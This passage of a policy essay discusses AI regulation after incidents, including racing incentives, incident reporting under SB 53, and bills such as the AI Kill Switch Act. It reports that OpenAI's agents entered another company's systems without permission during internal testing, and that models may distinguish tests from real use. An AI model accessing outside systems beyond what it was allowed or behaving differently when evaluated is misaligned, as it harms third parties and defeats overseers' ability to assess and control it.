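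### Would a worse incident change more?

Some people expect governments and companies to cooperate once a "warning shot" has frightened them, meaning an AI disaster that is serious but limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear alone would not stop companies from racing one another. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. A developer gains V by being first, and a disaster would cost it D whoever caused it. Its own system has a chance a of causing the disaster, and its rival's has a chance b. The advantage of going first is then:

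advantage = (V − aD) − (−bD) = V + (b − a)D

If the two systems are equally dangerous, the severity of a disaster (D) does not affect the result. A warning shot may convince both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but neither gains by letting the other go first. If a developer thinks its own system is safer, so that its risk of disaster (a) is smaller than its rival's (b), a larger D gives it more reason to hurry.

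Liability changes the result. If the developer that causes a disaster must also pay damages of L, the advantage falls by aL. The paper therefore predicts that a warning shot will work only if it leads governments to change the companies' incentives through liability or a similar measure.

This assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Airlines compete too, but they share safety data because a crash at one airline scares passengers away from all of them, and because several airlines can prosper at once. AI companies may turn out to be in a similar position. But the events of 2026 fit the model in one respect. The heads of rival companies publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down, which makes sense if each would lose by slowing down alone.

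Past AI incidents also give little reason to expect automatic reform. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that changes in law or policy followed 79 recorded AI incidents, or 7.45 per cent of those it examined. The share followed by changes in law is lower, because the figure includes changes to companies' own policies, such as TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch. But most of these incidents were far less serious than a fatal disaster, so they are a poor guide to what would follow one.

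### The evidence that later rules would need

The existing laws will produce some of the evidence a regulator would need to decide on stricter rules, but each kind of evidence has a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | What each company has promised to do | Companies write their own |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Dangers in models that are not yet on sale | The public can't see them |
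| Incident reports | What goes wrong, and how often | SB 53 leaves out evaluations |
| Monitoring after release | How often things go wrong for a given amount of use | Depends on what companies record |
| Independent audits | Whether the other reports are accurate | SB 53 doesn't require them |

Incident reports are probably the most valuable, because they are the closest thing AI has to aviation's accident and near-miss data. Deciding which incidents to include is difficult. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow definition so that important reports wouldn't be lost among minor ones. Aviation offers some support for this, since the 85 closest encounters near Reagan National were more informative than the 15,214 within a nautical mile. But a definition that leaves out the Hugging Face attack is too narrow. California could require a report whenever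 a system enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, even during a test, and still exclude the thousands of tests that harm nobody.

Incident counts also need to be adjusted for usage. If reports double in a year while companies run ten times as many agents, the agents have become safer. In aviation, this adjustment is possible because airlines record flight hours. Casper and colleagues' list includes reports on how companies use their models and how much computing power they consume, which could make a similar adjustment possible for AI.

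Someone must also investigate AI incidents. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, examined the Hugging Face attack and published useful findings, but only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. An airline can't set such terms for the NTSB. After the 787 fires, the NTSB could investigate Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's approval as well as the battery. An investigator with similar powers over AI companies could ask why OpenAI continued its tests after the first signs of trouble.

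SB 53 limits what outsiders can learn from official incident reports by exempting them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents reported to it, according to CalMatters (2025). The reasons for secrecy, such as trade secrets and security, are similar to those for protecting airlines' voluntary data, but they are weaker here because the law requires companies to report, so they can't respond to publicity by refusing. Legislators can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, so they may still have the evidence when they write the next law.

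Tests before release aren't enough by themselves, because an AI model, unlike a battery cell, may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until customers have the model.

### When evidence should lead to limits

Congress is also considering substantive rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review powerful models for up to 60 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer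 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline, which is a sensible protection against the delays common in aviation rulemaking.

The last two bills share a weakness with SB 53. They assume that the danger begins when a company offers a model to customers. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a review before release would have come too late. Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it might not have applied to that attack either. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

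The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development could apply to an internal test, but the requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent" would be hard to meet. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, a lawyer could have argued that no catastrophe was about to happen. A narrower trigger would be easier to apply. If an agent entered an outside system without permission, the company would have to stop that kind of test until an independent investigator had reviewed its safeguards. The FAA did something similar when it grounded the 787 after two battery failures, without knowing their cause or needing to estimate how many people another failure might kill.
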